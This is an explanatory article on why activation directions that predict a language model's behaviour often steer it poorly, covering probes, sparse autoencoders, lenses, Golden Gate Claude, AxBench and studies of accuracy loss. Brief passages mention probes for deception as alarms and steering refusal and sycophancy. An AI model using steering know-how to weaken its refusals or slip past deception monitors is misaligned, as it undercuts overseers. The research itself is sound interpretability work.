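# The predict/control discrepancy: why features that predict a language model's behaviour often fail to control it

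## Reading a model's internal state and changing it

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, hold their intermediate results as long lists of numbers. Researchers can often find a pattern in those numbers that reveals whether a concept such as coffee or dishonesty is present. They can usually read the pattern successfully, but writing it back in to make the model talk about coffee or stop being dishonest often works poorly. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) named this the predict/control discrepancy in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, after several groups had reported that the best vector for predicting a behaviour was not the best one for steering it.

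### Tokens, layers and directions

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often whole words. It converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the current vector and adds it on. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the step as

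$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell(h_\ell)$ is what the layer adds. The running total is the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector by a table of weights, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The scores become probabilities, the model picks a next token, and the process runs again with that token added to the text.

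Information flows only forward along the text. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with two sentences that both begin "The bar", one about closing time and the other about a piece of metal. The activation at "bar" is the same in both because the words that distinguish the two meanings come later.

Much of interpretability, the field that tries to work out what models compute internally, rests on the linear representation hypothesis. On this hypothesis an activation is a weighted sum of directions, one for each concept:

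$$x = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $v_i$ is a vector of length one that stands for concept $i$, and $a_i$ is the amount of that concept present. A concept that a method claims to find in this way is a feature. Suppose that a model has just processed "She ordered an espresso before work", and that the activation at the last token is

$$x = 3\,v_{\text{coffee}} + 2\,v_{\text{morning}} + 1\,v_{\text{work}}$$

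We can recover the amount of coffee by taking the inner product of $x$ with $v_{\text{coffee}}$, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. If the three directions were at right angles, the result would be exactly 3. In real models they probably are not, since a model seems to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. If the coffee and morning directions have an inner product of 0.1, the result is 3 + 2 × 0.1 = 3.2. Such errors stay small as long as the directions are nearly perpendicular and most concepts are absent from any one activation.

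### Finding coffee in the activations

Nobody hands the researcher $v_{\text{coffee}}$, of course. The simplest way to find it is to collect activations from texts about coffee ($H^+$) and from texts about other things ($H^-$), average each group, and subtract:

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

This is the difference-in-means direction. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares many methods on the same tests, computes it from just 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. The inner product of a new activation with $w$ is that activation's coffee score.

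A linear probe scores activations in the same way but gets its direction by training. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced it to study what a network's intermediate layers contribute. To train a probe for coffee, the researcher labels each activation 1 or 0, turns the inner product into a probability with the sigmoid function, and adjusts $w$ until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The training doesn't depend on how the model uses the information. If the coffee texts also tend to mention mornings, a direction that is partly "morning" will fit the labels well. Belrose and colleagues warn that probes can pick up spurious features of this kind. The difference-in-means direction has the same weakness.

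Both methods need labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns without them. It is a separate network that builds up a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries. The first half, the encoder, computes how active each feature is:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i^{\text{enc}} \cdot x + b_i^{\text{enc}})$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the active features:

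$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ and the $b$ terms are learned constants. Training penalises the error in the rebuilt activation and also the total activity of the features, which keeps most of them at zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic. On average fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the rebuilt activations captured at least 65% of the variance in the originals.

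Jørgensen and Hansen describe an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. Someone still has to work out what each feature means, usually with the help of another language model that examines the texts that activate the feature. The resulting labels can be wrong. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) used coffee as one of ten test topics in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* and found that a feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes encoded beans and coffee beans.

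The logit lens translates activations into the model's own vocabulary. It takes an activation from a middle layer, normalises it and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, as if the later layers added nothing. A high score for the token "coffee" suggests that the model is already moving toward predicting that word. Belrose and colleagues found the method unreliable. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, for example, the top-scoring token was often the input token in more than half the layers. The later layers' contributions don't average to zero, and the way a model represents a given feature drifts from layer to layer. Their tuned lens therefore first applies a learned correction to the activation $h_\ell$, $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$. Each layer has its own matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$, trained to make the lens's output match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. Both lenses estimate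 what the model will write next, whereas probes and difference-in-means find whatever distinguishes texts about coffee from other texts.

Researchers usually score detection by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If the concept is coffee, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passage about coffee gets a higher score than a randomly chosen passage about something else, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Wu and colleagues make the task harder by adding passages in which a word related to the concept appears in a different sense. Because AUROC depends only on how the passages rank, a direction can score 1 even if changing the activation along it would not change the model's output at all.

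### Putting coffee in and taking it out

An intervention is any deliberate change to the activations while the model runs, and steering is an intervention that aims to change behaviour. The most common form adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ is the steering strength. With $\alpha = 5$, the espresso activation goes from 3 units of coffee to 8, and an activation with 0 units goes to 5. Researchers typically make the same addition at every token, including those the model generates.

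Templeton and colleagues clamp an SAE feature instead. They encode the activation, set aside the part that the SAE fails to rebuild, replace the chosen feature's value with a fixed number, decode, and add the unexplained part back before the remaining layers run. Because the decoder is linear, all this amounts to

$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

where $c$ is the chosen value. Clamping is thus an addition whose size adapts to the token. With $c = 10$, the espresso token receives 7 more units of coffee and an unrelated token receives 10, and both end up at the same level. Not everyone who steers with SAEs uses clamping. Wu and colleagues simply add the decoder direction, as does *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can carry out SAE research by themselves.

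The lenses had no way to turn edited scores back into an activation, so Bhalla and colleagues built one. They raise the score of the token "coffee" above every other score, then apply a pseudoinverse, which approximately reverses the multiplication that produced the scores.

Removing a concept works by subtraction. To remove a direction $v$ of length one, take away everything that the inner product detects:

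$$x' = x - \langle x, v\rangle\, v$$

In the example, this subtracts 3.2 units of coffee when only 3 were present, because the other 0.2 came from the overlap with "morning". The excess is harmless here, but *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) cautions that an activation changed this way may not represent anything meaningful, and that some models then produce nonsense. With an SAE, one can instead subtract a feature's own contribution, $f_i(x)\,d_i$. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses this method to separate the features that a probe detects from those that drive the model's behaviour.

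### Golden Gate Claude

Hopes for this kind of control rose sharply in May 2024. Templeton and colleagues had found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When they clamped the feature to ten times its highest observed value, the model described itself as the bridge. Anthropic put the altered model online for 24 hours. It recommended spending ten dollars on the toll to drive across the bridge, and it wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

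Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), described the method as a "precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations, unlike prompting it to play a part or retraining it. The company hoped to make models safer by using the same technique on features related to deception or dangerous code.

The demonstration was causal evidence, because Templeton and colleagues had interpreted the feature only from the texts that activated it, and turning it up produced the behaviour that their interpretation implied. Similarly, when they turned up a feature for coding errors, the model reported an error in a program that had none. But they had chosen features with clear interpretations, and Bhalla and colleagues note that the demonstration was qualitative, with no systematic measurement. The altered model was also not very useful, since it brought up the bridge in reply to most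 questions. Templeton and colleagues usually had to push features beyond their observed range to get interesting results, but at around a hundred times their observed maximum the model typically broke down, for instance by repeating one token indefinitely.

### Measuring whether steering worked

The choice of steering strength can determine the result. Wu and colleagues try 14 strengths for each concept, pick the best one on half of their test instructions and report results on the other half, so that a lucky pick does not inflate the score. A given $\alpha$ also means different things for different methods, so Bhalla and colleagues compare methods by the size of the edit relative to the original activation, $\|x' - x\| / \|x\|$. The espresso activation has a length of about 3.9, so adding 5 units of coffee makes an edit about 1.3 times as long as the activation.

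A model that answers every question with "coffee coffee coffee" has taken up the concept, but it has stopped being a usable model. Hence the second measure, coherence, which Bhalla and colleagues define as the grammatical correctness, consistency and relevance to the prompt of the generated text. Since people cannot rate many thousands of outputs, researchers give the job to another language model, the judge, with written scoring instructions. In AxBench the judge awards 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three questions: does the response include the concept, does it relate to the instruction, and is it fluent? The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three,

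$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

with $c$ for concept, $r$ for relation to the instruction and $f$ for fluency, and it is zero if any of them is zero. A fluent, relevant answer that mentions coffee only weakly gets 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. The "coffee coffee coffee" answer gets nothing.

Judges of this sort make mistakes, but they agree reasonably well with people. Bhalla and colleagues had human raters blindly score 100 outputs from each of four models. The correlation between the human scores and those of their judge, a small Llama model, ranged from 0.71 for GPT-2 small, the weakest model, to 0.94 for Llama 3 8B.

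Steering can be compared with a prompting baseline, which is a written request for the behaviour that the intervention should produce, such as telling the model to talk about coffee. Wu and colleagues have a language model write an instruction for each concept, which they place in front of the user's request. Prompting requires no access to the activations and no search for the right strength, so an intervention that does worse needs some other advantage to justify the effort. Jørgensen and Hansen remark that the comparison can seem unfair, because developers train these models specifically to follow instructions. This objection doesn't apply when the goal is just to find the best available method, but it carries more weight when the comparison is used to judge whether a direction captures anything real.

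### Why it matters that reading does not bring control

The gap between detection and steering can be very wide. In AxBench, the linear probe reached an average AUROC of 0.94 for detection but scored only 0.10 out of 2 for steering, while prompting scored 0.89.

Control is one of the most common reasons researchers give for doing interpretability. Bhalla and colleagues call intervention a fundamental goal of the field, and mention removing bias and improving safety as typical motives. Detection is also useful by itself. For example, a probe for deception could raise an alarm, though it would not make the model more honest.

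A reading may also fail to give control because it misidentifies what the model uses. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) examined this in BERT, an earlier language model, by removing properties such as part of speech from its representations and measuring the effect on its word predictions. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the task. Templeton and colleagues note that an SAE feature could likewise respond consistently to something and still have no function. But a failed intervention does not prove that the reading was wrong, because the method used to change the model's state may be at fault.

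There are four candidate explanations. The first, which goes back to Wattenberg and Viégas, is that the directions that best predict a behaviour are often the wrong ones to intervene on, because a direction can correlate with a behaviour without causing it. The second is that the intervention produces off-distribution activations, unlike any that ordinary text produces, and the later layers turn them into bad text because they weren't trained on such activations. The third is that a prompt may do something no fixed vector can, since the model works out what an instruction requires at each point in the text, while the vector makes the same change everywhere. The fourth is that the comparisons may understate what interventions can do, because of mislabelled features, badly chosen strengths or a baseline that benefits from the model's training.

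## How interventions compare with prompting

Each of these explanations has to account for the same measurements. Golden Gate Claude had shown that an intervention could work, but not how well it worked compared with a prompt. Bhalla and colleagues and Wu and colleagues independently compared several interventions with a prompting baseline on the same tasks, and prompting did better in both studies. A 2026 study of a commercial steering tool then tested whether a steered model still answers exam questions correctly, which neither group had checked.

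All of this work used open models that are small or old by current standards. They range from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, to Llama 3.3 70B, and most have fewer than ten billion parameters.

### Getting a word into the text

Bhalla and colleagues chose an easy task to see how well the methods could do at best. Their ten topics were beauty, chess, coffee, dogs, football, New York, pink, San Francisco, snow and yoga. They wrote 210 open-ended prompts that could lead to almost any of these, for example "Check out this haiku I wrote:". While a model continued the prompt for 30 tokens, they pushed its activations toward a topic. The intervention success rate is the share of continuations that contained the topic's word or phrase. They tested GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

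To run very different methods on one test, they described each method as an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(xD), \qquad x' = z'D^{-1}$$

The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a list $z$ of scores that people can interpret, using a dictionary of directions $D$ and sometimes a function $\sigma$ such as ReLU. The researcher edits $z$ to get $z'$, and the decoder turns $z'$ back into an activation. $D$ is the learned dictionary for an SAE, the unembedding matrix for the logit lens (so each score corresponds to a token), and a single direction for a linear probe.

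To insert a topic through an SAE or a lens, they set its score to a multiple of the highest score in the list. If the highest score is 12 and the multiplier is 3, the score for "coffee" becomes 36, whatever it was before. For linear probes and difference-in-means, they added a multiple of the direction. They compared success at equal normalised edit distance, which is the size of the edit relative to the original activation.

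The linear probes classified every training and test sentence correctly, for every topic and in every model, but they steered poorly. Difference-in-means, which used the same 200 pairs of sentences, also had limited success at steering. The probes, difference-in-means and the SAEs all needed much larger edits than the lenses to bring the topic into the text. The logit lens and the tuned lens reached success rates of around 0.5 and 0.6 while the text stayed within one point of the unedited model's average coherence score. The other interventions reduced coherence more for the same success rate.

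Simply prompting the model to talk about the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of the interventions, even though the model could use up its 30 tokens before getting to the topic. GPT-2 small had no prompting baseline because it was not trained to follow instructions.

Bhalla and colleagues blame the weak results of probes and difference-in-means on spurious correlations in the training sentences, but they did not test this separately. Every method made the topic's tokens more probable even when the intervention failed and the word never appeared, although with SAEs the probability stayed tiny.

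The lenses outperformed the other interventions partly because the test favours them. A lens edit raises the score of the exact word that the researchers then look for, whereas a feature for coffee culture could fill the text with baristas and espresso and still fail because the target word is missing. The lenses also did the most damage for a given size of edit. Coherence fell sharply even at the smallest edits, but the lenses still did well overall because they needed only small edits to produce the word.

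The SAEs were at a disadvantage, however, because Bhalla and colleagues, unlike Templeton and colleagues, did not add back the part of the activation that an SAE fails to rebuild. Even before any intervention on the topic, the rebuilt activation therefore differed from the original by 38% of its length on Gemma 2 2B and by 164% on GPT-2 small. But text generated from rebuilt activations was generally about as coherent as normal text, so the rebuilding error alone doesn't explain the damage.

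When steered toward yoga with the logit lens at a good strength, Gemma 2 wrote about a holiday in Costa Rica and its yoga retreats. With the SAE feature, it wrote "The coolest wildlife I've ever spotted was a yoga class in a tree", and then started to repeat the story. At the highest strength, every method produced loops. The lens loops consisted of the word "yoga" or pieces of it, but the others had little to do with the topic. With the probe, the model kept writing "the one and only", and with difference-in-means it repeated "initially". Too strong a push toward yoga would explain the lens loops but not the others, so a hard push along the probe's direction must have disturbed something other than the topic.

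The methods' edits did not all point in the same direction. Bhalla and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the edits, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Probes and difference-in-means made similar edits, and the SAE edits somewhat resembled both. All three were nearly at right angles to the lens edits, even when every method succeeded. The edits include rebuilding errors, which may account for some of the angle. Still, edits in quite different directions seem able to make the model mention yoga. Bhalla and colleagues speculate that probes, difference-in-means and SAEs tend to find what the text has already mentioned, while the lenses find what the model is about to write. In GPT-2 small the lenses worked much better at late layers, which fits this account.

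Bhalla and colleagues got less consistent results on harder targets, which were religious language, gendered language and French, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. Prompting generally did best, especially for French, and no intervention worked reliably across models and targets. Most interventions made the model either repeat itself or produce remarks such as "did you know that the piano is actually a Christian Muslim?" Intervening with the logit lens often produced plausible sentences that mentioned religion, but the method could not be used for French because no single token stands for writing in French.

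The coherence scores behind these results seem sound. They agreed with human ratings, and they fell as a rule-based grammar checker found more errors, with correlations between −0.78 and −0.96. Perplexity, a more traditional measure, failed. It measures how badly a stronger model predicts the text, and "coffee coffee coffee" scores well because the next word is easy to guess.

### Detection scores beside steering scores

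Ten simple topics cover little of the wide range of concepts that researchers find in SAEs. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, from the published labels of SAE features. The labels range from "Biographical information about a person" to elements of C++ syntax. For each concept, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 training responses that contained it, and the Gemma model under test supplied 72 ordinary ones. To test steering, the researchers had the Gemma model respond to ten everyday instructions per concept, in up to 128 tokens each.

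In one example, the concept was "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences" and the instruction was to explain natural selection. With the matching SAE feature turned up, Gemma 2 9B began "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and described the participants' enthusiasm, as if reviewing a conference. The judge gave 1 for concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency, so the overall score, their harmonic mean, was 3 / (1 + 1 + ½) = 1.2. When prompted instead, the model compared natural selection to an artist chiselling a sculpture. This answer was fully relevant and scored 1.5 overall.

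The table gives the averages over the four layers. The last column shows how often a method beat the labelled SAE feature on the same concept, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) | Win rate against SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE, feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
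| SAE, feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 | 34.3% |

GPT-4o-mini produced the detection score for prompting by rating to what extent each passage contained the concept, without using Gemma's activations.

Linear probes, difference-in-means and ReFT-r1, a method that Wu and colleagues introduced, are statistically indistinguishable as detectors but differ by a factor of more than five as steering methods. The two SAE rows also show better detection without better steering. When Wu and colleagues picked the feature that best detected the concept in the training examples, instead of the feature whose label had supplied the concept, AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got very slightly worse. They attribute part of the SAEs' poor results to shallow labels, and Jørgensen and Hansen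 have since argued that SAEs can beat the simple baselines.

A high AUROC was also fairly easy to get. A classifier that only counted words, without access to activations, reached 0.914. Wu and colleagues note that word counts can exploit statistical biases in machine-written text. GPT-4o-mini had written the positive examples and Gemma the ordinary negative ones, so a direction could score well by detecting differences in style that don't affect what the model will write about. The scores in the detection column are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that a method has found the concept itself.

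The scores in the steering column also depend on some choices of method. Wu and colleagues tuned the training settings of probes and ReFT-r1 for detection, not steering. For SAEs, they also tried clamping, as in Golden Gate Claude, but it scored only 0.088. The supervised steering vector came last even though its training aimed directly at control. This method learns the vector that makes the example responses most probable when added to the activations. In the paper's sample output for this method, the model produced gibberish even at the lowest strength tested, so the range of strengths may have started too high.

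Even prompting scored less than half the maximum. The prompts instructed Gemma to include the concept even where it seemed out of place, and many of the concepts fit badly with an everyday question.

The two models also differed greatly, which the averages don't show. On Gemma 2 2B, at the earlier layer, ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 and prompting 0.698. On Gemma 2 9B, prompting rose to about 1.07, but ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 at one layer and 0.401 at the other. The larger model responded much better to instructions but was no easier to steer. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect the gap to close with size.

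The comparison also depends on what counts as an intervention. Wu and colleagues group LoReFT with finetuning (further training of the model), although it edits the model's activations and leaves its weights unchanged. The edit depends on the activation and takes place in a learned space of a few dimensions rather than along one fixed direction. On the 2B model, LoReFT scored 0.701 and 0.722 at the two layers, about level with prompting. On the 9B model, it too fell behind prompting, with 0.777 and 0.764. A sufficiently flexible edit can thus roughly match a prompt on a small model, whereas adding a single direction did not at either layer.

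For every method that adds a direction, increasing the strength made the responses less relevant to the instruction. At the earlier layers, it eventually made the concept less visible as well. Steering's weaker performance therefore cannot be explained simply by the researchers using too small a multiplier.

### Training one direction for both jobs

ReFT-r1, short for rank-1 representation finetuning, is the exception among the single-direction methods. It uses one direction $w$ to detect and to steer, and its training depends on both. It first scores each token's activation $h_i$ much as a probe would:

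$$a_i = \text{ReLU}(h_i \cdot w)$$

Then it averages the $k$ highest scores in the passage and adds that multiple of $w$ to the activation at every token:

$$h_i' = h_i + \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} a_j\right) w$$

Suppose that $k$ is 2 and that five tokens have scores of 0, 6, 1, 0 and 4. The two highest average 5, so every token receives $5w$. The model then predicts the example response from the altered activations, and training adjusts $w$ to minimise

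$$-\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i \notin \text{top } k} a_i$$

$x$ is the instruction, $y_t$ is the response's token at position $t$, and $P$ is the probability that the altered model assigns to that token. The second term penalises scores outside the top $k$, in this case the score of 1, so that $w$ responds to only a few tokens.

If $w$ does not respond to a passage about the concept, the push is zero and cannot help the model predict the text. If $w$ responds but pushes the model toward something else, the text becomes less probable and the loss goes up. A linear probe only has to respond to the concept. After training, the researchers drop the averaging rule and add a chosen multiple of $w$, as they do with the other methods.

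ReFT-r1 detects concepts about as well as a linear probe and steers more than five times as well, so a single vector can sometimes do both. But many directions detect a concept almost equally well, and training only for detection doesn't favour the ones that also steer well.

Two further experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest that small errors in a direction harm steering more than detection. In one, they trained a network to produce ReFT-r1 directions from written descriptions of concepts. For new concepts on Gemma 2 9B, the generated directions detected about as well as the originals, with an AUROC of 0.965 against 0.966, but their steering score was only 0.466 against 0.630. In the other, they learned a mapping from the 2B model's directions to those of the 9B model. The translated directions detected concepts slightly better than the larger model's own, with an AUROC of 0.974, but still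 steered worse, with a score of 0.541. A plausible reason is that a small error in $w$ rarely changes which of two passages gets the higher score, whereas steering adds the error to every activation along with $w$.

### The cost in correct answers

AxBench does not measure whether a response is correct, and a fluent, relevant response can still be wrong. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) examines the correctness of responses steered with Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. The user describes a behaviour in ordinary words, such as "be funny". Auto Steer then generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds the SAE features that distinguish them, and produces a short list of features to change, with a value for each.

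Sprejer and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B on 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, using three from each of its 57 subjects. The models reasoned step by step before answering. Every question was tested with each of 14 behaviours under four conditions: a control with no mention of the behaviour, a short written request for it, Auto Steer, and the request combined with Auto Steer. GPT-4o-mini rated behaviour and coherence from 1 to 5.

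| Model and measure | Control | Prompting | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Llama 8B, coherence | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| Llama 8B, accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B, behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| Llama 70B, coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| Llama 70B, accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

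Here the intervention produced more of the target behaviour than the prompt on both models. But it also lowered accuracy compared with the control, by about 18 percentage points on the smaller model and about 12 on the larger one, while prompting did not lower it at all.

But prompting also had little effect, raising the behaviour score by 0.20 on the smaller model and 0.02 on the larger one. Some behaviours had little room to improve, since answers to exam questions already scored about 4.9 for being professional in the control condition. The prompt was also just a brief request, while Wu and colleagues had used detailed instructions written for the purpose. A better prompt might well have matched Auto Steer on behaviour, so the result is better evidence of the drawbacks of steering than of the limits of prompting.

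Steering generally did more harm when the target behaviour was further from a normal exam answer. Llama 8B gave only 32.2% correct answers when steered to be funny, with an average coherence of 1.4. Its accuracy stayed near 61% when it was steered to be concise or diplomatic. "Educational and accessible" fits the pattern less well, because accuracy dropped to 24.7%, roughly what random guessing among four options would give, even though the style seems harmless in an exam.

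Sprejer and colleagues conclude that steering disrupts a model's reasoning as well as its wording, because less coherent responses were also less often correct. Responses with a coherence near 1 were right 30 to 35% of the time, and those with a coherence of 5 were right 70 to 90% of the time. But across individual responses the correlation was only about 0.30, and difficult questions could lower both coherence and accuracy even without steering. Responses without a properly marked answer also counted as wrong, and most of these were incoherent, so some of the lost accuracy may be a failure to write the answer down.

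The study used only one steering strength, the one Goodfire recommends, so its results don't show whether weaker steering would have preserved accuracy. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, set a limit on lost accuracy and looked for the strongest steering within it. Raj steered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using difference-in-means directions for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. Raj chose each strength on one set of questions, then tested it unchanged on new ones. With a limit of 1 percentage point, 37.5% of the chosen interventions still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on the new questions. The share was 72.7% with a limit of 3 points and 76.8% with a limit of 5.

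Steering can therefore work within a small limit on accuracy loss, but not reliably. Some of the failures at the 1-point limit may be noise, because Raj required the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to stay within the limit, which is strict with 1,200 to 1,500 questions per benchmark. However, the behaviour measure was lenient. It was the probability the model gave to one of two prepared answers, and the effects did not always carry over to text the model wrote freely. Interventions that passed could also damage abilities the limit didn't cover.

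### Newer steering methods

Several groups have tried to build better directions, and by late 2026 the gap on AxBench had narrowed. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) start from a difference-in-means direction and filter out the components along which other concepts vary more than the target does. On Gemma 2 9B this scored 0.84, compared with 0.48 for plain difference-in-means and 1.03 for prompting. On Llama 3.1 8B it scored 0.78, compared with 0.97 for prompting. The study used a different judge and fewer concepts than Wu and colleagues did, so its scores can't be reliably compared with theirs.

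But Xenos and colleagues also steered for truthfulness, personality traits and emotions, and on these tasks their method beat prompting on all three models they tested. On Llama, steering scored 83.1 out of 100 for personality, and prompting scored 75.2. On Gemma, the prompt for truthfulness lowered the score from 79.5 to 71.9, while steering raised it to 92.2. Prompting may be especially good at putting a topic into a text, which is what AxBench and the yoga test mostly require. The comparison was a little uneven, since the researchers tuned the steering for each concept but used a short instruction as the prompt.

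They also had 23 people rate 296 of the AxBench responses. The human ratings put the methods in the same order as the judge did, which supports using such judges to compare interventions. The sample contained no prompted responses, so the human ratings don't confirm prompting's lead.

Prompting also did less well than the steering method of Xenos and colleagues over a long conversation. They gave Qwen3-8B an instruction at the start and tracked its replies for 20 turns. The share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 91% to 71% with prompting and from 93% to 80% with their method. With plain difference-in-means steering, it fell from 36% to 10% as the model began repeating itself. The test covered only five concepts, but it shows that an intervention on every new token can outlast an instruction given once.

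Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison so far in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. They tested 23 methods, including prompting and finetuning, on AxBench-style concepts with the same two Gemma models. Besides fluency and relevance, they measured knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests, and they varied the strength of each method instead of using a single setting. Some interventions expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but all of these had larger side effects overall. The overall figure depends on the weight given to each measure, so a user who cares only about mathematics or only about fluency could reach a different conclusion.

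Trained interventions tended to do better than those computed directly from average activations. When Yang and colleagues switched the prompts to other languages, the steered concept usually still appeared in the output, but relevance and fluency fell more than they had in English. They think steering's main practical attraction is that its strength can be adjusted, unlike a prompt's. Increasing the strength can make a concept more pronounced than a prompt does, but in their tests the side effects generally increased too.

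## The view that predictive directions are the wrong ones to push

The linear probes in AxBench detected concepts well but steered poorly. One explanation is that a probe can use anything that tends to accompany a concept in the training texts, whereas an intervention works only if it changes something that the later layers use.

Researchers raised this objection to probes before it became common to steer chatbots. *Decodability is Not Causality* traces it to Hewitt and Liang (2019) and Belinkov (2022), who pointed out that a model need not use the information that a probe can decode from it. Elazar and colleagues' experiments on BERT supported the point. The objection was then about what a probe can prove about a model. It became a practical problem when researchers began adding probe directions to activations and found that other directions worked better for steering.

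### Four early reports

Wattenberg and Viégas coined the term predict/control discrepancy after four groups had run into the problem in 2023 and 2024. All four groups worked with Llama models.

Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, looked for a direction in a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model that tracks utility, or how desirable a situation is. They found candidate directions with several methods and tested each one in three ways. First, they used it to pick the better of two scenarios. Second, they had the model continue 250 half-finished scenarios, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted, and used a sentiment classifier to check whether adding it made the text more positive than subtracting it did. Third, they removed the direction and measured how far accuracy fell. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, found the direction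 that picked the better scenario most accurately, but adding or subtracting that direction had little or no effect on the text. Difference-in-means did best over the three tests.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simple true and false statements, such as the false claim that the Spanish word "fruta" means "goat". Their prompt showed the model two labelled examples and then a new claim to label TRUE or FALSE. They added a truth direction to the activations to make the model accept false claims, or subtracted it to make the model reject true ones. They scored the effect as 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the model labelled false claims TRUE as confidently as it did true claims, or labelled true claims FALSE as confidently as it did false claims.

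On Llama 2 13B, directions learned from statements about cities had effects of 0.13 and 0.19 with logistic regression and 0.77 and 0.90 with difference-in-means, even though the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish claims about equally well. On the 70B model the effects were much closer, at 0.55 and 0.99 for logistic regression and 0.58 and 0.89 for difference-in-means.

Some of the difference on the smaller model may come from the size of the edits. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it would raise its probe's score for an average false statement to that of an average true one. Under this rule, the logistic edit is shorter than the difference-in-means edit unless the two directions are the same.

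In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to get LLaMA-7B to answer more truthfully on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained a probe on the output of every attention head, a component that brings in information from other tokens, and then shifted the outputs of the heads whose probes were most accurate. The main score, which rewards answers that are both truthful and informative, was 30.5% without any intervention, 31.2% with random directions, 34.8% with the probes' own directions, and 42.3% with difference-in-means. The probes' directions were therefore only slightly better than random ones. Edit size can't explain these differences, because the researchers searched for the best strength for each direction separately.

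In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) found a discrepancy between two sets of probes that they had trained in the same way but on different tokens. Their dashboard shows users what a chatbot has inferred about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and lets them change those inferences. When the researchers set a user's socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some earlier.

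The reading probes used the activation at the end of an added sentence such as "I think the age of this user is", while the control probes used the activation at the end of the user's own last message. The reading probes were slightly more accurate, at 94 to 98% against 91 to 96%. The researchers then pushed equally far along both kinds of direction to produce one answer for each of two contrasting users, such as an adolescent and an older adult. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the users on 93 to 100% of the questions with the control probes and on 80 to 93% with the reading probes.

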